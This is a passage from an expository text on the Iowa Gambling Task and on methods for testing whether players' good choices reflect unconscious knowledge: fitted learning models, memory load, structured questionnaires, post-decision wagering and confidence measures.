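Suppose two learners have each taken eight wins and the big loss from B. One has α = 0.2 and a Q of −163. If it happens to try B again, it needs five wins in a row before Q is positive. The other has α = 0.8, so its Q falls much further, to −900, but two wins in a row raise it to +60.

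A person who chooses like this can still remember the whole game. Asked about deck B, the patient recalls the $1,250 loss and says that the deck is bad, but the last two wins may count for more when picking a card. On this view, the report and the choice draw on different records, and the person can lose money even when both records are working as usual. This is one way to explain the patients' behavior without appealing to an emotional signal. It doesn't refute the Iowa group's explanation, because a missing signal might be why old losses have so little influence. Maia and McClelland considered it an open question why these patients can report the change and still persist.

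A useful follow-up would be to question patients during the game with shuffled decks as well. If patients who can name the bad decks avoid them, their trouble with the original order is overcoming an old preference. If they name the bad decks and choose them anyway, they have a more general difficulty acting on what they know.

Healthy people show a milder version of the same gap. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, notes that players generally know more about the decks, consciously, than their choices fully reflect. It also mentions the proposal that the knowledge and the behaviour come from partly separate mechanisms. Exploration or boredom could explain much of the gap in healthy players. It's hard to say how much either could explain in the patients, because the 1997 experiment had only three such patients, although patients who kept losing money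 would have had little reason to keep exploring A and B. Whatever the cause, a bad choice is not good evidence that the person doesn't know which decks are better.

### What a fitted model can settle

A researcher can fit a model to the choices to test which process might have produced them. The model needs the update rule and a second rule that turns the stored values into choices. A common choice rule gives each deck a probability proportional to e^(θQ), where Q is the deck's stored value and θ sets how strictly the learner follows these values. If θ is zero, the learner picks at random, and if θ is very large, the learner nearly always takes the deck with the highest stored value.

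With the values after nine cards from each deck and θ set at 0.02 per dollar, the model gives D a probability of 52 per cent, C 33 per cent, A 14 per cent and B 1 per cent. If the player chooses D next, the model has done better than random guessing, which would give each deck 25 per cent. The researcher repeats this for every card and looks for the α and θ that make the player's whole sequence of choices most probable. The researcher then fits a rival model in the same way and compares the two, with some penalty for the rival if it has more adjustable numbers.

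Comparing models can show whether a learner that stores only four numbers, one for each deck, could have made these choices. If it predicts them as well as a model that keeps track of each deck's payoffs, the choices give no reason to credit the player with anything more. The comparison can also count against a simple model. Wang and colleagues found that their Bayesian model, which included the payoffs they had told players about, predicted choices and bets better than several established models, including a form of reinforcement learning. Their players were probably using what they had been told about the game.

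But a close fit still leaves more than one explanation possible. Halving every result and doubling θ gives the same probabilities, so the choices can't distinguish one player from another who cares half as much about money but follows the values twice as strictly. People also tend to stay with a deck for a while, so a model that predicts the previous deck again may do quite well without any learning. "Repeat the last choice" is therefore a useful baseline, and more demanding than random choice.

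Models that offer very different psychological explanations can fit the same Iowa data, whether they include somatic markers or only a simple update rule. Stocco and Fum describe an earlier model from their own group in which somatic markers link decks to outcomes and make bad outcomes easier to recall. They report that it explains many of the findings, including some that seem to contradict the somatic marker hypothesis.

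The main limit is that a fitted value of −163 doesn't show whether the player is aware of it. One player may feel a vague reluctance to touch B, while another may be thinking explicitly that B has been awful lately. If both choose the same cards, the model will fit both equally well. Choices alone can show that players didn't need elaborate knowledge, but they can't show that the simple kind is unconscious.

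### Occupying working memory

Researchers can test whether players' choices depend on consciously tracking each deck's results by making that tracking harder. According to the review *Emotion-based learning*, Maia and McClelland thought the Iowa game makes conscious tracking easy, because players can think for as long as they like and see each result as a clear number. Researchers can add a second task that loads working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Players who have to remember a string of digits, for example, can't easily keep a running account of four decks. If their choices still improve, they are probably learning in some way that needs little deliberate thought.

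Players have generally done worse when a second task loads their working memory. *Components of working memory and somatic markers in decision making* (2004) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which a second task led to poorer play in a modified version of the game. In an experiment where the decks also changed position between cards, only players with a light memory load were choosing significantly better halfway through the game. So good play seems to draw on working memory, and a bodily signal alone looks less likely to explain it.

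In that same earlier experiment, the second task also interfered with the development of somatic markers. If a load disrupts both the tracking and the markers, the loss of either could explain the poorer play, so the result doesn't show that players need conscious knowledge. Even the simple update rule would work less well, because it needs r, and a player busy with digits may not take in what the card paid. Moving the decks adds another demand, since players have to find each deck again before they can apply what they have learned about it.

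Changing when the load comes would separate some of these possibilities. One group could first learn the decks without the load, then choose under load with no results on the screen. If they still picked the good decks, this would show that they could use what they had learned without much deliberate thought. A second group could be under load only while the results were on the screen, which would test learning instead. Both groups would also have to answer questions about the decks, because a player who chooses well under load may still be able to say exactly why.

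## Asking questions sensitive enough to find what the subject knows

If a player chooses well but says nothing useful about the decks, the player may have nothing to report, or the experimenter may have asked a bad question. The 1997 experimenters couldn't tell which was true because their two questions were too general. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked new players specific questions about each deck, and most of the gap between what players chose and what they could report disappeared.

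### Why open questions miss knowledge

The question "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" mentions no decks, wins or losses, so a player must first work out what to search memory for, whereas a player choosing a card has four decks in view and only needs to compare them. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe a memory experiment by Nelson that shows why this matters. People learned a list of items and tried to recall them without help. They then recognised some of the items they had failed to recall. When the recognition test came first, people later recalled none of the items they had failed to recognise.

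Players may also remember something and decide not to mention it. *Implicit Learning* (2023), a review chapter, notes that people may report only what they feel confident about and leave out what they consider trivial or irrelevant. Shanks and St. John give the example of people who notice fragments but don't report them because they think the experimenter wants general rules.

Subjects may also tire of the questions. A player in the Iowa game answers the same ones nine times. Maia and McClelland noticed that answers to open questions tended to get shorter as the game went on, and they suspected that the students, who were playing for course credit, wanted to finish quickly. Participant 36 used 22 words to explain her rating of deck A at card 20. At card 90 she used five: "Because the winnings are $100." When Fernie and Tunney repeated the experiment, some players gave such minimal answers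 to the original questions that the experimenter had to prompt them.

Even a specific question may fail if people don't try hard to answer it. In an experiment by Reed and Johnson, people pressed keys to follow a target that moved through a repeating sequence of positions. They became faster, but when they later had to tell old sequences from new ones, they did no better than chance. Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure, paid people for each correct decision, and found very high recognition. According to *Implicit Learning*, the payment was the only difference between the two studies. But the participants also differed, so paying half of one group would have been a cleaner test. Still, boredom is a serious alternative to unconscious knowledge as an explanation for the poor recognition in the first study. The Iowa players weren't paid for good answers either.

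### Two requirements for a test of awareness

Shanks and St. John proposed two requirements for any experiment that claims to show unconscious learning:

- **The information criterion.** The information that the experimenter looks for in the report must be the information that is responsible for the person's performance.
- **The sensitivity criterion.** The report test must be sensitive to all the relevant conscious knowledge.

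They illustrated both with an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, in which people pressed a key to show which of the four quadrants of a screen contained a target. The trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of these groups, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule, but none of them could state the rule.

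But Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could give all four earlier positions and the position that followed. People could get faster while knowing less than that. For example, a target in quadrant A on trial 6 made A or D twice as likely on trial 7 as B or C. Someone who had noticed only this could have prepared for the right half of the screen, reported the pattern accurately, and still been counted as unaware. The 1997 card experiment has the same problem if one compares players' choices with the conceptual period.

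The sensitivity criterion is harder to meet, because it is nearly impossible to show that a report test finds everything a person consciously knows. Shanks and St. John suggest a more practical aim: making the report test at least as sensitive as the choice measure. To do this, the experimenter keeps the two situations as alike as possible and changes only the instructions. If people see the same display and have at least as much reason to search their memory during the report test as when choosing, they are unlikely to use conscious knowledge in their choices that they can't recall when asked. In the card game, the question "Which deck would you keep if you could have only one?" comes close to matching the choice measure, because the player answers it by choosing a deck.

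Shanks and St. John argue that a result could satisfy even these demanding criteria, and they cite an experiment by Lovibond. He showed people two kinds of slide and followed one kind with an electric shock. During the slides, people kept adjusting a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some people's expectations never differed between the two kinds of slide, and neither did their skin conductance. If their skin conductance had differed, the result would have met the criteria for learning without awareness.

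A more serious worry is that a very sensitive test may also pick up unconscious knowledge. *Implicit Learning* makes this point about recognition. An item may seem familiar only because it is easy to process, so a person may correctly call it old without remembering it. Similarly, a player might rate deck C highly because of a vague attraction to it, which is roughly what a somatic marker should produce. A less demanding question misses fewer informed players, but it also makes it harder to be sure that a correct answer comes from conscious knowledge. This is a good reason to ask for both a simple preference and the facts behind it.

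Newell and Shanks later added two criteria, reliability and immediacy, to the original two, and renamed the information criterion "relevance". A reliable test isn't affected by things that have no influence on the behaviour, such as a wish to make a good impression. An immediate test is given during the task or soon after it, before people forget. Newell and Shanks cite the 2004 questionnaire as an example of careful measurement because it has several questions about the same knowledge.

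### The 2004 questionnaire

Maia and McClelland randomly assigned 40 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to two groups of 20. Both groups played 100 cards and answered questions at the same points as the players in 1997. One group answered the two original questions, and the other filled in a structured questionnaire. The researchers distinguished three levels of knowledge:

- **Level 0:** the player has no conscious knowledge that favours one of the two best decks.
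- **Level 1:** the player consciously prefers one of the two best decks, but knows nothing about the decks' outcomes that would justify this.
- **Level 2:** the player has the preference and also knows something about the outcomes that would justify it.

These levels correspond roughly to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods, except that the "best" decks are judged by the experience-based standard. The 1997 claim holds only if players choose well at level 0. Maia and McClelland thought it would still be interesting if players chose well at level 1, since they would then have a preference they couldn't justify.

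The questionnaire gave four measures of this knowledge:

| Measure | What the player gives | Level | What counts as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck ratings | A score for each deck, from −10 to 10 | 1 | One of the two best decks gets the highest score |
| Single deck | The one deck to keep for the rest of the game | 1 | The player names one of the two best decks |
| Expected net | The average result to expect from each deck | 2 | One of the two best decks gets the highest figure |
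| Calculated net | The deck's win, the number of losses in ten cards and the average loss | 2 | One of the two best decks has the highest result when the researcher combines these answers |

The researcher works out the last measure like this:

calculated net = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

Suppose a player says that deck B pays $100 a card and has one loss of $1,250 in every ten cards. The calculated net is 100 − (1/10 × 1,250), or −$25 a card, which is the deck's actual long-run average. If the player remembers the loss as $900, the calculated net is +$10, and B looks profitable. So a player could be quite sure that B is dangerous, slightly misremember the size of the loss, and seem not to know it on this measure.

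The order of the questions also mattered. Players rated the decks before they estimated any results, and they estimated the expected net before the separate figures for wins and losses. Otherwise they might have worked out their ratings from the figures they had just given. This precaution works within one round of questions, but from the second round on, players knew what they would be asked. Whether the questionnaire itself taught them about the decks is a separate problem.

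### What the players could report

Most players showed knowledge on all four measures every time they were questioned, including the first time, after only 20 cards. This is weak evidence by itself, because a player who answers at random will favour one of the two best decks half the time. Also, the two best decks at card 20 often included deck B, so some of this early knowledge was only knowledge that B had paid well so far.

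The match between answers and choices is better evidence. Twenty players answered at nine points, which gives 180 comparisons. If half the choices had been good and the answers had been random, about 45 good choices would have lacked a matching answer. On the ratings and on the single-deck question, there were only four, two of them from participant 41. The other two came at cards 20 and 30, when players were still trying out the decks and could easily have picked a good one by luck. So at level 0, almost no good choices need to be explained by unconscious knowledge.

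The results at level 2 are a little less clear. At a typical questioning, about two of the players who chose well and had a matching preference passed one of the numerical measures but failed the other. Maia and McClelland suggest that players may not keep running totals. They may instead estimate from the cards they recall when asked, and recall different cards for the next question. If players also choose by recalling a few cards, they will sometimes pick a worse deck than the one they name. Apart from participant 41, only one player chose well and had a matching preference but failed both numerical measures.

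Players also tended to show knowledge of the best decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices, the reverse of the 1997 claim. This removes the main reason for thinking that they chose well without being able to report anything relevant, though it doesn't prove that they based their choices on what they could report.

Fernie and Tunney gave 16 players the structured questionnaire and found that their numerical knowledge was poor. At the end of the game, players' estimates of the average result did not correlate with their actual results on any deck. The net calculated from their answers correlated strongly with the real figure for deck A (0.92). For the other three decks the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.46, which is not significant in so small a group. Players gave all four decks mostly negative ratings, but they rated C and D above A and B, and most had this order right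 by the second questioning.

So players seem to learn which decks are better without learning what the decks pay. The 2004 scoring can hide this because it depends only on which deck the player gives the highest figure. A player who thinks that C earns $200 a card and B earns $150 reaches level 2 as long as C is among the best decks, even though both figures are far off. Reaching level 2 therefore doesn't show that a player understands the game accurately. This hardly matters for explaining the choices, since knowing the order of the decks is enough to pick a good one.

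### A player who could explain but not calculate

The player who failed both numerical measures was participant 36. At cards 40, 70 and 80 she chose one of her two best decks and gave one of them her highest rating, but her figures pointed to other decks. These were her answers at card 40:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mean result so far | +$10 | +$4 | +$27 | +$25 |
| Rating | −2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
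| Expected net | +$50 | +$80 | +$40 | +$20 |
| Calculated net | +$60 | $0 | +$47.50 | +$10 |

She should have played B according to her expected nets and A according to her calculated nets, but she took 26 of her next 30 cards from C. When the researchers asked her to explain her ratings, she said that she disliked A "because it still provides a large loss" and that she hadn't lost much on C. She could therefore state a good reason for playing C.

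Maia and McClelland think she may have had trouble with the idea of an average. They had to explain it to one or two players during the experiment but didn't write down which ones. Her answers at card 70 suggest another problem. She gave deck A an expected net of $70, higher than for any other deck, but said she rarely used it and so didn't really know. The form required a number for every deck, and the scoring treated this one like any other estimate.

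Some caution is warranted, because the researchers used the verbal explanations only to classify her, after her numbers had failed to support their conclusion. Explanations are also easy to interpret generously. At card 40, she said she had often lost on D, when she had lost there once. Still, her reasons for avoiding A and playing C are clear enough and fit both her ratings and her choices. An experimenter who had asked only for numbers would have recorded her as having a preference she couldn't justify.

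### How coding rules move the date of knowledge

Researchers have to classify the answers to open questions, and the 1997 paper gives few details about how this was done. Maia and McClelland wrote a decision tree to classify the answers of the group that got the original questions. It had six categories, from no professed knowledge to a full understanding of both good decks. Three students who did not know the purpose of the experiment used it to code every answer.

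This still left two decisions. A player might understand that C is good and why, but say nothing about D, and the researcher has to decide whether this counts as conceptual knowledge. The researcher also has to date the knowledge either from its first appearance or from when the player kept it, as with the end of the pre-hunch period. The same answers, averaged over the three coders, give these dates:

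| What the player must express | Dated from first appearance | Dated from when the player kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct hunch | Card 43 (12% never) | Card 62 (37% never) |
| Understanding of at least one good deck | Card 62 (25% never) | Card 74 (47% never) |
| Understanding of both good decks | Card 72 (60% never) | Card 91 (77% never) |

A researcher could thus use the same answers to report that players understood the game at card 62 or at card 91, on average. The later figure is less reliable because each average includes only players who reached the stage in question. If 77 per cent never did, the figure of 91 describes fewer than five of the 20 players. None of these combinations quite reproduces the 1997 result, in which players reached the conceptual period at card 80 on average and 30 per cent never reached it.

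Fernie and Tunney applied the same rules to 16 new players who had answered the original questions. On average, players reached a hunch at card 43 under the lenient rule, which counts a hunch when it first appears, and at card 73 under the strict rule, which requires players to keep it. For conceptual knowledge, the average ranged from card 53 to card 83.

Even with structured questions, the point at which players appear to know which decks are best depends on how their answers are scored. In the group that answered the questionnaire, the ratings showed knowledge at card 22 on average under the lenient rule and at card 39 under the strict one. Both averages count players as knowing if they gave their highest rating to one of the two best decks. If players must give their two highest ratings to the two best decks, the averages rise to card 33 and card 59.

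The lenient rule is particularly risky with questions that force an answer. A player who rates the decks at random has an even chance of putting one of the two best on top each time. Under the lenient rule, this player will almost certainly seem to acquire knowledge at some point, on average at card 30. Fernie and Tunney's lenient result for the calculated net was card 26, which is hardly any earlier. The strict rule is much harder to meet by luck. Half of all random players would never meet it, and the rest would do so at about card 90. By comparison, the strict result for the ratings is convincing, because 80 per cent of players met the rule, at card 39 on average. The calculated net again looks weaker, because half the players never met the strict rule on it, the same share as for random players.

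Open questions carry less risk of this kind, because players who know nothing are unlikely to volunteer that C is a good deck and explain why. Fernie and Tunney therefore used the lenient rule for the open questions and the strict rule for the ratings, which gave similar estimates of when knowledge emerged, card 43 and card 39. Using different rules is reasonable because the two tests have different weaknesses. But they chose these rules partly because the estimates agreed with each other and with earlier work, so the agreement is not independent evidence that players' knowledge emerged at about card 40.

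### The 2005 exchange

The same journal published Sanfey and Cohen's commentary, *Is knowing always feeling?*, three weeks after the 2004 paper. They argued that the paper's main effect was to set a standard for evidence of an unconscious influence. They also wrote that results from the card game had led to the somatic marker hypothesis, so doubts about the game would seem to threaten the theory.

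Bechara and colleagues objected to this history in their 2005 reply, saying that the theory came from patients with intact intelligence and impaired emotions and that the card game had only added support for it. They accepted that the new results undermined the practice of simply asking people what they know, and that the hunch period began earlier than they had shown. But they denied that this weakened the theory, which they said was about emotional signals, not how much players consciously know.

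This is a fair defence of the theory, since nothing in the questionnaire measured emotion, but it does little to support the claim that made the 1997 experiment famous. The reply still describes healthy players as preferring the good decks before they had "adequate" conscious knowledge. That is a much weaker claim than saying they had no idea what was going on, because players without adequate knowledge could still have had a correct hunch.

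One of Bechara and colleagues' arguments did concern timing. They said that players' skin conductance began to rise before choices from the bad decks at a point in the game when the 2004 study had found only minimal knowledge, so conscious knowledge was unlikely to have caused the rise. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied in *The somatic marker hypothesis: still many questions but no answers* that the two studies had used different standards for a good deck, so they rescored the answers by the designers' standard. By card 50, at least 80 per cent of the players knew on every measure that the $50 decks were the good ones.

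The more natural reading of this is that at least 16 of the 20 players answered correctly at card 50 itself. That would be strong evidence, because random answers would produce such a result on any one measure less than 1 per cent of the time. If it instead means that they had answered correctly at least once by then, it is very weak evidence, because about 94 per cent of players answering at random would have done so after being questioned four times.

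On the first reading, most players knew about the $50 decks by the time the Iowa group's hunch period began. The rejoinder gives no figures for earlier cards, so some players may have favoured these decks before they could identify them, for example at card 35. No one in either study questioned the players before card 20, although the pre-hunch period starts at about card 10. Researchers could ask sooner and more often, but each extra round of questions would give players another reason to think about the decks.

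## Replacing questions with bets and confidence ratings

Players who have to rate all four decks every ten cards will probably think harder about the decks than players who aren't questioned. The 2004 questionnaire may therefore have produced some of the knowledge it measured. This would be reactivity, a change in a subject's knowledge or behaviour caused by measuring it. Bechara and colleagues raised this objection in 2005, and other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by replacing the questions with bets or confidence ratings.

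### Whether the questions teach the answers

Maia and McClelland looked for reactivity by comparing the choices of their two groups. The group with the detailed questionnaire took about five more cards from the good decks, C and D, on average (63.55 against 58.6). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but the confidence interval runs from about four fewer good cards to 14 more, so the effect could still be real.

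The questionnaire's one visible effect was that players who filled it in were more likely to choose one of their two best decks on the next card. The other group showed no such peak. The questionnaire's last question asked players which deck they would keep, so Maia and McClelland suspect that they then picked the deck they had just named. After that card, the two groups made similar choices.

Both groups answered questions at the same nine points, so this check can't show how people play when nobody asks them anything. It also covers only choices, and a questionnaire could improve what players can say about the decks without changing which ones they choose.

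The answers at card 20 are more helpful, because nobody had questioned the players before then. Newell and Shanks report that 80 per cent of players already gave their highest rating to a deck that was good according to their own results so far, and 85 per cent named such a deck as the one to keep. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Repeated questioning can't explain these answers, but a single question might, if being asked to rate deck A makes a player recall its cards for the first time. Such a player could have given the answer earlier if asked, but may not have had the thought until the question came up.

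*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes a patient with amnesia whom Édouard Claparède pricked with a pin hidden in his hand. Afterwards she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, but denied remembering the pinprick. When he kept asking why, she answered that "you never know who might have a pin in his hand". It is hard to tell whether the questions brought back a faint memory or she noticed herself pulling away and worked out a reason.

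A researcher can put each question to a fresh copy of a language model. The nearest equivalent with people is to question each player only once, some at card 20 and others at card 50.

### Betting on the chosen card

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) proposed post-decision wagering as a way to avoid the questions. The subject makes a choice and then bets a small or large amount that it is right. Someone who knows that the choice is good should bet high. Persaud prefers bets to questions because money gives people a motive to reveal what they know, and because they don't have to interpret words such as "aware" or "confident".

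In Persaud and his colleagues' version of the card game, players chose a deck and bet £10 or £20 before seeing the result. Good decks paid the amount of the bet and bad decks paid twice that, but the bad decks also had larger penalties. Newell and Shanks report that players reliably chose the good decks from about card 40, but their bets didn't start to favour those decks until about card 70. Persaud and his colleagues concluded that the early preference for the good decks was unconscious.

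They also tried adding questions. In Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that the gap between good choices and good bets disappeared when players had to examine what they knew every ten cards. According to Wang and colleagues, the gap closed with the detailed questions from 2004 but remained with the open ones from 1997.

The detailed questionnaire changed how people bet. This is the best evidence that it is reactive, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire gave them new knowledge. A player who has just rated deck C at 8 out of 10 may feel surer about staking £20 on it, even if he would have given the same rating without having thought about it before.

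Newell and Shanks doubt that players become aware only at card 70, when most players in other studies could identify a good deck at card 20. They also note that Persaud and his colleagues didn't report the players' answers to the questions, which would have shown whether the low bettors could already name the good decks. They think it more likely that the bets were a poor measure of awareness.

In the card game, a player also has reason to bet low on a good deck, because the bet pays out on one card and even a good deck has some losing cards. A player may be certain that deck D is profitable in the long run and still be nervous about its next card.

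### Why a low bet need not mean ignorance

Consider a simpler bet, in which the subject wins the stake if the choice is right and loses it if the choice is wrong. With a probability p of being right and a stake w, the expected gain is

w × p − w × (1 − p) = w(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings should bet high on the slightest hint. If p is exactly one half, the stake makes no difference. Colin Clifford and colleagues pointed out that always betting high is therefore a best strategy whatever the subject knows. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi reply in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness* (2015) that betting low on pure guesses earns just as much on average, so always betting high isn't the only best strategy. But since both stakes are equally good on a guess, a high bet doesn't prove awareness either.

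In practice, people do bet low when they have some evidence, and the result can look like unconscious knowledge. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions from noisy evidence, shows how. In a simple example, a subject has to say whether a faint pattern is on a screen, and the evidence on each trial is a single number. The number averages +0.5 when the pattern is there and −0.5 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 1. The subject answers "yes" if the number is above zero and "no" if it is below, and is right 69 per cent of the time.

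Now suppose the subject bets high only when the number is more than 1 unit from zero. In 100 trials, the results will be roughly these:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High bet | 31 | 7 |
| Low bet | 38 | 24 |

The subject bets high on only 45 per cent of its right choices and 22 per cent of its wrong ones. When it bets low, 61 per cent of its choices are still right. A researcher who takes a low bet to mean "I'm guessing" will conclude that the subject knows more than it is aware of. But the subject has only one piece of evidence on each trial and uses all of it for both the answer and the bet, so its low bets come entirely from caution.

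These figures are close to a famous result from the 2007 paper. GY, a patient with blindsight from damage to the visual areas of his brain, can often say correctly whether something is in the blind part of his visual field, though he denies seeing it and insists he is guessing. Scientific American reports that he was right in 70 per cent of trials but bet high on only 48 per cent of his correct choices. Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal-detection model in which the choice and the bet use the same evidence can reproduce this behaviour.

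Persaud responds that wagering never assumed separate evidence for choices and bets. If GY used the same information for both, he used it profitably for his choices and unprofitably for his bets, which Persaud finds hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. Betting cautiously does cost money. With stakes of 1 and 2, the subject in the example earns about 62 units in 100 trials and would earn 77 by always betting high. But people often turn down favourable bets while fully aware of the odds.

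GY's bets are therefore weak evidence of unawareness, and the case for it rests mostly on his insistence that he sees nothing. Koch adds that GY bets high when he consciously sees the stimulus. That comparison would be much stronger if the visible stimulus were faint enough that he was also right about it only 70 per cent of the time. If he then bet high far more often than in his blind field, accuracy couldn't explain the difference.

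The model fits another experiment from the same paper less well. People memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed them. They were right 81 per cent of the time and bet high on 45 per cent of their right answers and 32 per cent of their wrong ones. A single-evidence subject with the same accuracy and the same rate of high bets on right answers would bet high on only about 9 per cent of wrong ones. People may therefore have used information in their judgments that they didn't use in their bets. But the result could also arise if some people bet high on nearly everything and others on almost nothing, which would bring the two averages closer together, or if some people settled on a mistaken rule and were confident in their wrong answers.

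### What losses do to bets

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is the obvious source of this caution. Suppose losing a pound matters λ times as much to a subject as winning one. Changing from a low bet to a high one adds the same amount to the possible win and the possible loss, so it is worth doing only if p > λ(1 − p), or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the subject should bet high whenever the chance of being right is above one half. If λ is 2, the chance should be at least two-thirds. In the signal-detection example, evidence 1 unit from zero means a 73 per cent chance of being right, which is the threshold for a subject with a λ of about 2.7.

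That is an ordinary amount of loss aversion. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated an average of 2.74 in 13 people. The figures are only roughly comparable, because their model also lets the value of money change with the amount. Their subjects briefly saw a string of letters, decided whether it was a word, and bet on their decision. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. The larger the high bet, the less often people chose it after a right answer, even though they were just as good at recognising the words. A low bet can therefore reflect the size of the stakes rather than a lack of awareness of what was on the screen.

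Loss aversion made people bet less, but mostly left their high bets on the right answers. The exception was the words that were hardest to see. For these, the statistic for how well bets separated right from wrong answers fell from 0.91 with the £1 bet to 0.50 with the £10 bet. So correcting for how often a person bets high doesn't entirely remove the effect of loss aversion.

Recent wins and losses can also influence bets. In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!*, a study of streaks in a two-choice task, people bet more after a run of losses, but their confidence ratings didn't rise. If people in the Iowa Gambling Task do the same, they will sometimes raise their bets right after losing money on a bad deck, and their bets will make them look less informed than they are.

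Instructions can also affect how much players bet. Wang and colleagues found that players bet high less often than a model of their knowledge predicted, but the players had been told that the best strategy was to bet $25 while exploring the decks and $50 once they noticed the good one. A player who was 70 per cent sure which deck was good might reasonably have decided that he was still exploring. The instructions would then explain his low bet without an unconscious feeling of risk.

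Ferraioli and colleagues proved that post-decision wagering measures awareness only if the subject is rational, weighs gains and losses equally, and has no expectation about the next trial based on earlier ones. Few people meet all three conditions, and the Iowa Gambling Task violates the last one by design, because players are supposed to learn from earlier cards.

### Betting with nothing to lose

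Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets with verbal confidence ratings on the letter-string task, using sweets instead of money. One group of 40 students bet one or two sweets on each judgment, while another group of 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups judged about two-thirds of the strings correctly, but the first group bet only one sweet 63 per cent of the time, while the second said they were guessing 46 per cent of the time. Bets were no better than verbal ratings at separating right judgments from wrong ones. More cautious bettors also seemed to have less conscious knowledge (a correlation of 0.52), but the verbal group showed no such relationship. One solution is to remove the possibility of losing.

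A third group of 30 used what Dienes and Seth call no-loss gambling. After judging a string, the student shuffled two face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet, and picked one. The student then chose whether to bet on the judgment or on the card, winning a sweet if the bet succeeded and losing nothing if it failed. Since the card wins half the time, a student who thinks the judgment is more likely to be right than wrong should bet on the judgment, however much they dislike losing.

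With this method, students bet on their own judgment 72 per cent of the time and were right in 75 per cent of those cases. When they chose the card instead, their judgment would still have been right 58 per cent of the time, which Dienes and Seth take as evidence of knowledge that the students weren't aware of having.

The difference between 58 and 50 per cent is probably real, but hidden knowledge may not be needed to explain it. Suppose a single-evidence subject is right 71 per cent of the time overall, as these students were, and chooses the card whenever the evidence is among the weakest 28 per cent. The model then gives 56 per cent correct for the card bets and 77 per cent for the others, close to what happened. This subject treats any chance of being right below about 61 per cent as no better than a coin toss. That is a small error in judging one's own odds, and calling the result unconscious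 knowledge seems an overstatement.

Dienes and Seth also found almost no correlation between risk aversion and no-loss bets (0.04), and say this rules out any correlation above 0.11. But with 30 people, the usual confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.39. The method's design is a better reason to trust it, because there is no loss to avoid by choosing the card.

A student who is guessing has the same chance of a sweet either way, and so has no incentive to choose the card. Dienes and Seth therefore had to ask students to choose it if they had no preference. Ferraioli and colleagues proved that some problem of this kind is unavoidable, because no payment scheme can make honesty the single best strategy for every subject regardless of their attitude to risk.

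Newell and Shanks cite work by Konstantinidis and Shanks in which bets in the card game matched deck choices very closely once loss aversion was removed. This makes the 30-card delay in the 2007 experiment look more like caution than unconscious knowledge.

### Measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong

Confidence ratings are a simpler way to avoid losses, but people use rating scales differently. One player may answer "fairly sure" where another, equally confident, answers "certain". Researchers therefore look at metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence distinguishes its right choices from its wrong ones. They try to measure this separately from how confident the subject is overall.

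A common measure is the area under the type 2 curve. ("Type 2" means that the judgment is about the subject's own choice and not about the outside world.) Suppose a player rates confidence from 1 to 4 on 20 cards, of which ten come from good decks and ten from bad ones:

| Confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bad choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The researcher first counts only a rating of 4 as high confidence, which covers 40 per cent of the good choices and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Counting 3 and 4 as high covers 70 per cent of the good choices and 30 per cent of the bad, and counting 2, 3 and 4 covers 90 and 60 per cent. The researcher then plots these pairs, with the bad choices on the horizontal axis, and joins them to the corners at 0 and 100 per cent. The area under the resulting curve is 0.75.

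The area is the probability that a randomly picked good choice has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked bad one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate good choices from bad ones, and an area below 0.5 means that the player tends to be more confident in the bad choices.

Because the calculation uses every possible dividing line between high and low confidence, a generally cautious player can score as well as a bold one. But the area still depends on how good the choices are. The subject in the signal-detection example, with d′ = 1 and an accuracy of 69 per cent, would have an area of about 0.66 if it reported its evidence perfectly. If the pattern were easier to see, with d′ = 2 and an accuracy of 84 per cent, equally perfect reporting would give an area of about 0.80. As Rahnev (2024) argues, a good measure of metacognition should not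 change just because the task gets easier.

Confidence ratings and bets are also limited because they show whether the player thinks the choice is good, but not why. Dienes and Seth distinguish knowing that a string of letters follows the rules from knowing the rules, and a person can be aware of the first without being aware of the second. In the terms of the 2004 questionnaire, a confident choice of deck C suggests a conscious preference, but doesn't show whether the player could justify it.

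### Is awareness necessary for good play?

Zapata, Comay and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task*, applied this measure to the card game. Players chose a deck, rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that they had chosen well, and then saw the result. For each of five blocks of 20 cards, the researchers calculated every player's share of cards from decks C and D and the area under the type 2 curve, and tested whether players with a larger area also made more good choices. They ran the first study online with 44 people, then preregistered a second and ran it in a laboratory with 47.

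| Block | Online: good choices | Online: area | Online: slope | Laboratory: good choices | Laboratory: area | Laboratory: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | Chance | 1.07 | Below chance | Below chance | 0.79 |
| 2 | Chance | Chance | 0.01 (not significant) | Chance | Chance | 0.27 (p = 0.053) |
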